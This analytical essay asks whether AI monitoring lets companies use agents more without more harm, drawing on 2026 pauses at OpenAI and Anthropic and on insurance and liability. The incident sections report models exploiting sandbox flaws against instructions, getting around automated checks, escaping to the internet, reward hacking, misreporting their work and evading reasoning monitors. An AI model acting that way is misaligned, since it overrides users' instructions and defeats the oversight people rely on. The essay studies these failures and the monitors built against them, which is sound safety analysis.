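During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training, testing or using some of their models because they could not control them well enough. The companies lost research time and computing power, and OpenAI also lost a planned product. They later said what had allowed them to restart, so these cases show how much of the loss monitoring let them recover. Better monitoring was usually one of the conditions for restarting, but not the only one.

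| Restriction | Length | What ended it | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, internal use | Unpublished; over some weeks before July 20 | Monitoring of whole sessions, further training, new tests | Use of the model by staff |
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Research time |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements | Progress on later versions of Astra |
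| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still closed on August 31 | A new monitor, and manual review for some | Training in those environments |
| Advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra | From its release in September, with no end date | Access for testers first, then for more defenders | Use by most customers |
| OpenAI's most capable models, training and internal use | September 20 to October 1 | Attack tests, repairs and faster shutdown | 11 days of work, and live internet access during training |
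| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November | A product release |

### The long-horizon model

The case closest to the optimists' claim involves an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May, the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's use by a limited number of staff. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions asked for a public posting, and the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could make one. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other entrants had already copied the method.

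In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic check stopped it, but it found a way around the check. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that judged one action at a time, although the user would not have approved the result.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

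These results are encouraging but vague. OpenAI gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of replays, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing when replayed. OpenAI also built the safeguards in response to these failures, so the safeguards might do worse on new ones. The severity ratings depend on the setting too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. Such a command may matter little on a research machine, but it could cause an outage on a server running live software.

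OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This was partly due to training. The model had been worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and it stayed aligned for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember them. In the formula for net value, training lowered p, the chance of harm, while the monitor raised d, the share of harm detected. OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

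The monitor also interrupted staff, because OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative, and the company has been adjusting it to interrupt them less often. Even so, staff could use the model under supervision after a pause in which nobody could use it, which is what the optimists predict. The gain was modest, because staff regained roughly the limited access they had before the pause rather than wider access.

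### The training pauses

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its monitoring did not yet cover every research run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped while it closed this gap.

OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the model behaved. On August 18, a significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety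 research to the new environments first. OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how much the changes cost or how long the delays were.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, after the new requirements were in place. Some smaller experiments remained on hold.

The next stoppage came within a month. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on September 20. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, as the company prepared to restart, teams of agents tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these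 flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed on October 1. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

OpenAI says the improved shutdown system can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. This shortens the last part of t₂, the time between noticing an incident and stopping it, but it doesn't help people decide sooner whether to give the command.

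The computing that researchers went without gives a rough price for the internal part of the September pause. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Eleven days without it comes to about $6,600 for that researcher, minus the value of whatever older models could do instead. The research may be worth far more than the computing.

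Anthropic paused some testing and training after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the training pauses were meant to give the company time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes.

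For its evaluations, Anthropic built a monitor that recognises attempts to probe or escape the environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then adapted the monitor for training, where a model might otherwise learn to avoid it. Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed a better version of the monitor. The second group had to stay closed until the monitor was good enough, which makes the link between monitoring and usefulness unusually direct.

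### Monitoring built too late, or a lasting limit

Most of the lost training time seems to have resulted from building monitors late. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records from the rest afterwards. It relied largely on how the test environment was configured, and later decided it needed several layers of defence. Both companies built new monitors within weeks, apparently without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. If so, they had been well below the safety-usefulness frontier and could have avoided much of the disruption by acting sooner.

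In February, Anthropic staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards in training without doing the assigned work. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier copy of the model. The later pauses lasted weeks, though they involved different problems. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company has less work to discard if it notices bad behaviour early.

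The case for a lasting limit starts with the September incident, which happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. Anthropic says that improving monitoring and reducing cheating in training get harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments. If training keeps producing models that look for forbidden shortcuts, each generation may need new monitors, and perhaps another pause while the company builds them.

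Human review was also a bottleneck. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated system flagged. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and readmitted them only after repairs. Reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, a mistake that an earlier monitor wouldn't have prevented, and flawed environments stayed in training longer as a result.

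Monitoring did not lead OpenAI to restore live internet access during frontier model training, either. In November, OpenAI still considered it responsible to train these models without that access, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement "an offline world". A model that has to work on the real web may learn less from a copy of it, though OpenAI doesn't say how much less. Better monitoring might eventually allow OpenAI to restore access, but for now the company prefers a restriction that doesn't depend on a monitor's accuracy.

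OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing used to run a model. That is far more than the 3 to 5 percent Apollo reports for Watcher Live, even though OpenAI also starts with checks that need little computing and sends only suspicious activity to those that need more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass this cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its computing it monitors.

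Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and monitors everything they do. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing each task needs, the company loses one-sixth of its output, or about 61 days of work a year. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. Judged only by lost computing, the loss from a year of full monitoring would therefore be more than twice that from the two pauses.

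This comparison is rough and probably too harsh on monitoring, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its computing, and the 25 days leave out the longer wait for its largest run and the work of rebuilding its systems. But it shows that monitoring earlier would have replaced a visible loss with a steady one. The stronger reason to accept the 20 percent is the harm monitoring could prevent, including another attack on an outside company.

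OpenAI has also told policymakers that safety "does not stand in the way of progress". The safeguards made research slower than careless training would have, but faster than leaving the training switched off.

### Limited access to Astra

GPT-6 Astra was a harder problem, because it could be dangerous even when it did what its user asked. On August 7, OpenAI paused some work on the model and delayed its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's cyber abilities.

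By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold in its safety rules. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release the model but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. More defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

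Monitoring helped make the general release possible. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the classifiers would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the company's programming agent, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. The loss from a false stop, h in the formula for net value, is therefore greater for a business that has built Astra into its own product than for a person using ChatGPT or Codex.

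Monitoring helped less with the advanced cyber abilities. As Hugging Face found during its investigation, safeguards can't always distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI opened these abilities to selected people first because knowing who the customer is can solve part of this problem. Astra also doesn't refuse every forbidden request. In tests designed to get forbidden cyber help from it, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught the remaining requests, about one in 12.

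The restriction could therefore outlast improvements in monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra also met the Critical threshold in November, so the reason for the restriction remained. An optimist could still count selective access as a gain, because without a way to verify and monitor customers, OpenAI might have had to withhold these abilities from defenders as well.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her explanation in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

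A monitor can stop a model that oversteps, but it can't finish the task properly in the model's place. If a model exceeds its authority in 10 percent of tasks, even a perfect monitor will interrupt one task in ten. The model may also report its work dishonestly, and the user may rely on that report even after every individual action has passed the checks. OpenAI wrote that Astra's monitors could not replace good alignment, and that it wanted future models never to trigger them.

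How much OpenAI sacrificed is debatable. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so the company lost only the extra value its successor would have brought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that holding back the successor was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, a company with no interest in safety might also have held it back, so the decision is weak evidence of a trade-off. The trade-off was real, however, if customers would have paid for the extra capability despite the model's flaws.

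The delay was also less of a setback than starting again would have been, because OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further training. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, although GPT-6 Astra was already harder to monitor than earlier models.

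OpenAI released a model that was no better aligned overall than the one already on sale, together with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Someone who expects monitoring to remove the trade-off can argue that those safeguards made the release possible. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI has to rely more heavily on safeguards with each version, while the evidence those safeguards depend on gets weaker. The test results fit both accounts, and only experience with the model in use could favour one of them.

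### Monitoring as a condition of training

In the summer, OpenAI stopped first and expanded its monitoring afterwards, but on September 28 it proposed the opposite order. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this a "north star" and concedes that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

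The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and should keep records that nobody can alter. A live monitor with a high detection rate should alert a person on call and automatically pause a training run before it does harm. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't address whether a company may use the finished model internally or sell it.

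Automatic pauses need an extremely low false alarm rate. Suppose the agents in a training run take 10 million actions a day, and the monitor wrongly pauses the run once per million actions. If staff need 30 minutes to clear each alarm, the run is paused for five hours a day. Extra stages of checking can reduce this loss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of checking before a human responds, from simple probes of the model's internal activity to an automated investigation. Pausing only the affected part of a run would also help.

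OpenAI's account of its long-horizon model gives no figures for "considerably more", which could mean an improvement from 20 to 40 percent or from 90 to 99. A convincing safety case would need those figures.

The time needed to collect this evidence may conflict with commercial plans. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that pacing AI development means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By her definition, a company that builds and tests its monitor sooner can resume training sooner. But Axios cautions that market pressure will influence how long companies are willing to wait.

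By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders have a smaller role so far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations had still not verified the fixes.

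## Whether trusted monitoring leads companies to take more risk

Optimists expect a company to give agents more work, and more valuable work, if it trusts its monitoring. But more work gives agents more chances to do harm, so wider use could offset some or all of the safety that monitoring provides.

### What holds companies back

Large companies are expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey links the shift to large companies building more of their own technology, which is a different explanation from better monitoring.

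Managers often say that risk holds them back. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents in another 2026 McKinsey survey gave security and risk concerns as the main barrier. About one in five respondents to the May and June survey said that operating costs limited their company's use of AI. According to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*, the research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. A monitor would help with the risk controls but add to the costs.

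Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 agents in regular or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. About 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Teams said they deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents under control. One agent, for example, could only write bug reports for engineers, not change the live software.

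The builders worried mainly about whether their agents worked, so these limits may be weaker evidence than they seem for the optimists' view that companies would use agents more if they could control them. Thirty-eight percent ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. To persuade such a team to lift its ten-step limit, a monitor would have to catch ordinary mistakes as well as deleted databases and leaked secrets. That is hard in fields such as insurance, where an error may show up only later as a financial loss. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. That fits the optimists' claim, but it is a single case. The data are from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

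Companies that get the most from AI seem to control it more. Tinkoff and colleagues single out 92 respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of their company's operating profit and with significant value overall. These respondents were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling non-coding agents, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. The controls may have made the wider use possible, but a company with more agents also has more to guard against. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a report on 100 insurance industry respondents, which claims that provable governance gives insurers the confidence to use AI in higher-value work. The report also found that many insurers had AI governance policies but couldn't test or prove them.

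Neither survey compares similar companies with and without a monitor. The rise in code changes that Anthropic reports for auto mode is closer to such a comparison, but its business customers chose the mode themselves. Many users already let their agents run commands without approval, even with no monitor. For them, a monitor could add safety without leading them to give the agent more work.

### What insurers will cover

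Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their terms may be better evidence of that risk than a manager's answer to a survey. If monitoring makes agents safe enough to trust, insurers should charge less to cover a monitored agent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how lower premiums could lead more companies to use AI. Companies adopt controls to get the lower premiums, the controls become standard and cheaper, and more companies become willing to use the technology.

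So far, many insurers are preparing to reduce their cover for generative AI. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for it this year. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower one removes only that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were filing with state regulators to be able to use the exclusions.

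*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says that Verisk is also considering exclusions for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. An insurer that has not considered the agent is unlikely to offer a discount for monitoring it.

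Some new insurance products address AI agents directly. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell for small and medium-sized American businesses, available from January 1, 2027. It covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. A seller's commitment to pay when its own monitor fails is a stronger assurance than a published detection rate. But Harbor's offering is still only a plan, and a single large claim could exceed the $10 million it has just raised unless other insurers share the risk.

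Insurance could make monitoring a condition of using an agent. In the earlier example, a task is worth $50 and 1 task in 1,000 causes a $100,000 loss. An insurer that charges 30 percent more than the claims it expects would charge $130 a task without a monitor, and $13 with one that detects 90 percent of harmful tasks. Because the task is worth only $50, the agent is worth insuring only if it is monitored. With insurance, the company would earn $34.60 a task from the monitored agent instead of $37.60, but it would no longer face a loss that might ruin it.

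More than 90 percent of businesses surveyed by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, saw a need for such insurance, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. Interest was higher among firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident, so insurers may attract the riskiest customers. Insurance can also make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Monitoring could have a similar effect if companies see it as a reason to relax.

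### What happens to the safety gained

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. The best-known study is by the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 examined American rules that required safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the equipment. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced total deaths, and argued that protected drivers had taken more risks in response. Some of his data suggested that deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians.

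*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, cites similar findings from other fields, such as rougher play in youth ice hockey where helmets were compulsory. It also describes the psychologist Gerald Wilde's 1982 theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they accept. If Wilde was right, safety equipment alone would do little to reduce accidents in the long run.

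Later evidence on cars gives weaker support for the idea that people take more risk when they are better protected. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths across the United States, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign that belts made drivers more careless. How much people offset a safety measure by taking more risk therefore seems to depend on the activity. Results for drivers may not carry over to companies, because a driver may speed up without noticing, while a company deliberately expands its use of agents as more uses become profitable once each action does less harm.

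Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each action causes an average of 10 cents of harm, or $1,000 a day. A monitor cuts the harm per action by 90 percent, to one cent. If the company changes nothing else, total harm falls to $100 a day. If it lets the agents take 10 times as many actions, total harm returns to $1,000 a day, while output is 10 times higher.

The general result depends on how strongly use responds to safety. Let h be the expected harm per action and Q the number of actions, and suppose that Q is proportional to h^(−ε). A larger ε means that use grows more when harm falls. Total harm is then

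$$hQ \propto h^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

so safer actions reduce total harm only if ε is below 1. For the monitor in the example:

| Response of use to safety (ε) | Actions a day | Harm per action | Total harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 cent | $100 |
| 0.5 | 31,600 | 1 cent | $316 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | 316,000 | 1 cent | $3,160 |

A company that reported only its harm per action would look equally safe in all four cases. Total harm can also mislead, because it leaves out the harm people would have done in the agents' place. If people used to carry out the 90,000 extra actions in the third row and caused 5 cents of harm per action, switching to agents removes that $4,500 of harm a day. If nobody would otherwise have taken the extra actions, there is no such reduction.

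AI developers may respond in the same way. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* asks why deployed systems might be just as risky several years after a safety breakthrough that every developer knows about. The model behind the app is by Robert Trager and four colleagues, who worked with Modeling Cooperation to build it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a related model, in which the safety s of a system depends on the computing power X spent on safety and on the system's performance p:

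$$s = \frac{A X^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

Here A stands for the quality of safety techniques, α for how much extra computing power helps, and θ for how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. If θ is 1, a breakthrough that doubles A allows a developer to double performance with no gain in safety. A developer under pressure from rivals has a reason to do that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but they stop racing if it is high. Monitoring that lowered the risk could therefore restart a race that the firms had stopped because of the danger.

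Competition can also cause risk-taking on its own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the riskier kind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a more hopeful result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competing states. If the rivalry is moderate, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. Where competition is the main cause of risk-taking, withholding a monitor would not make developers cautious, because they would take much the same risks without one.

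### Whether safety can make a failure worse

Risk compensation at worst usually returns people to the danger they started with. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures for AI could leave everyone worse off. They imagine a climber who is bound to fall and who asks for chalk when she is only a few feet up. The chalk would improve her grip for a while, so she would fall from higher up and might die instead of breaking a bone. Their argument about AI has four premises:

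1. A serious failure will happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make it likely that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year as AI advances. If monitoring delays the first failure by three years, that failure does eight times as much damage. Monitoring would then reduce expected damage only if it had more than a seven-in-eight chance of preventing the failure altogether.

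The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. A monitor that stops this year's agent from deleting tables is equally harmless, unless it leads people to build or deploy more powerful agents. They suggest that one way this could happen is that AI that seems safe attracts funding, which speeds up progress.

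One reply is that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect safety. Even if safety kept up on average, a brief lapse would be enough to cause the damage. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee safety, but they don't show that failure is certain. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely monitoring is to prevent the failure and how quickly the damage grows, and nobody has measured either.

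Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would work against a very powerful AI, but they concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber would get higher but could also grab them to slow her fall. Sandboxes, spending caps and fast shutdown systems are like the handles, since they make a company more willing to use an agent but also limit the damage a failure can do. A monitor without such limits is more like the chalk, which helps the climber get higher but doesn't slow her fall.

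People can also learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues respond that their reasoning applies again to each new attempt, but this assumes that the lessons from one attempt do little to improve the next. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the behaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and that the public reacted fiercely. A control that quietly stopped every small failure might remove such warnings. A monitor that records what it blocks can preserve them while still preventing the damage, as long as the company studies the records and shares what it finds.

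*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests avoiding the problem by choosing safety research that doesn't make AI more capable in general. A monitor seems to qualify, since it doesn't make the agent more intelligent. But having a monitor may lead a company to connect the agent to more systems, which increases the harm the agent could do.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum essay, also argues that safety work can backfire, but for a different reason. Cautious developers adopt more safety standards than reckless ones and may lose their lead as a result. Monitoring that takes few resources would weaken this argument, because caution would put developers at less of a disadvantage. But it would strengthen the argument about the climber, because everyone could advance faster.

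### Who bears the loss

A company will use an agent if the agent's net value to the company is positive, even if outsiders suffer most of the harm. Suppose a harmful task causes a loss of $1 million, of which the company bears $100,000 and outsiders bear the rest. With the other figures from the earlier example, the average results per task are:

| | Company | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
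| Agent not used | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent used without a monitor | −$50 | −$900 | −$950 |
| Agent used with 90% detection | $37.60 | −$90 | −$52.40 |

Without a monitor, the company would lose money by using the agent, so it leaves the agent off and nobody is harmed. With a monitor, using the agent becomes profitable, so the company turns it on. The monitor prevents 90 percent of the harm from each task, but society as a whole is still $52.40 worse off per task than if the company had never bought the monitor. This happens even though the company knows the exact risk and isn't careless. If it had to pay for the whole loss, it would wait for a monitor that detects more than 95 percent of harmful tasks.

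Companies bear some of the cost of the harm they cause. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. It suggests that companies may adjust how they use AI to how safe they have made it, and become more cautious as the stakes rise.

If policymakers made it clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose, the company could have to pay the $90 that outsiders lose. That would depend on the form of liability. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, explains that a claimant will generally have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the harm. A company with a good monitor could argue that it took those steps. If it won, outsiders would still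 bear the $90 loss, and the company would have no reason to use the agent less. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful, so every extra task would add to its expected bill.

Stewarts says the victim's own cyber insurance may also cover an attack by an agent. The victim would then get help sooner, but its insurer would bear the cost unless it could recover the money from the operator.

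The effect of safety rules also depends on which companies they cover, because one company often builds an AI system and another adapts it for customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this arrangement and finds that weak rules can make the system less safe if they apply only to the company adapting it. In the same model, suitable rules for both companies commit each of them to safety, and can make the system safer and better than it would be without regulation.

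Penalties can have side effects too. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances use staff's internal reports of safety problems to deny executives liability cover. This would give executives a reason to act on a monitor's alarms, but it could also discourage them from looking for problems.

### Losses too large to pay

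Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million. A monitor that halved the risk for $5 million a year would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the company only $500,000, so the company would not buy it, even under the strictest liability rules.

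Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimated direct losses of about $100 billion from a severe AI event, as a scenario rather than a forecast. Available cover is far smaller. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and that the head of another AI insurer says the largest developers cannot get the billions of dollars of cover they want.

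Some people in the industry want the government to pay for losses above what companies and insurers can bear. Terrorism insurance is a precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted cover until governments agreed to share the risk. A similar scheme for AI would compensate victims, but the public would bear the losses that companies already have the least reason to prevent. The government could offset this by charging for the cover or requiring good monitoring in return. Neither liability nor a government scheme can compensate for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make a claim, so protection against that has to be in place before an agent is switched on.

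## What evidence would tell the two positions apart

A company can run an agent for a year without an accident and learn very little about its monitor. If serious harm occurs in 1 task in 100,000 and the agent does 20,000 tasks a year, the company has an 82 percent chance of an accident-free year with no monitor at all. A monitor that prevents 90 percent of the harm raises that chance to 98 percent, so an accident-free year is likely either way. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that one success shows that an agent can do a task but reveals little about tail risk, the chance of rare and extreme failures.

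A detection rate is weak evidence when it comes from the company that built the monitor. Zhu and Cai note that companies' reports on their own systems often lack independent replication, fair comparisons and complete denominators, such as the total number of attempts. Outsiders may also find problems that the company missed, as METR and Redwood Research did in their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Even a correct detection rate would not settle the dispute, because it doesn't measure how much work the agent still gets done under monitoring.

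Wider use of agents does not show that companies trust their monitors either. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. They also report that no mature infrastructure existed for monitoring agents at that scale, so most of the rise was probably not due to good monitoring.

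Telling the two positions apart requires knowing how much work the same agent would have done, and how much harm it would have caused, without the monitor.

### Five tests

| Question | Measure | Result if monitoring removes the trade-off | Result if the trade-off stays | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output gap shrink? | Work lost by a monitored agent compared with an unrestricted one, at a fixed level of harm | The gap shrinks with each model generation | The gap stays the same or grows | Tasks become too easy for newer agents |
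| Does monitoring get cheaper? | Full cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's own cost, at a fixed detection rate | The share falls | The share rises | The price of running agents also changes |
| Do people have less to do? | Share of actions that need a person, together with total harm | The share falls and harm does not rise | The share falls only if harm rises | Agents split their work into smaller actions |
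| Does monitoring change what people delegate? | Delegated work and total harm when a company assigns monitors to teams at random | Teams delegate more and total harm falls | Teams delegate no more, or total harm does not fall | Teams influence one another |
| Do independent insurers and auditors trust monitored agents more? | Premiums, exclusions and audit conditions for similar agents with and without monitors | Monitored agents get better terms that last | Monitored agents get no better terms | Careful companies are more likely to buy monitors |

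To measure the output gap, researchers would run the unrestricted agent on a copy of the company's systems with invented customers. They would set a limit on harm, such as 1 harmful task in 1,000, make the monitor just strict enough to meet it, and count the tasks each agent finishes. If the unrestricted agent finishes 60 tasks and the monitored one 54, the gap is 10 percent. The gap might shrink to 5 percent in the next generation, with 80 and 76 tasks finished, as optimists expect, but then grow to 20 percent in the one after that, with 90 and 72. Researchers would need to follow several generations before drawing a conclusion about the trend.

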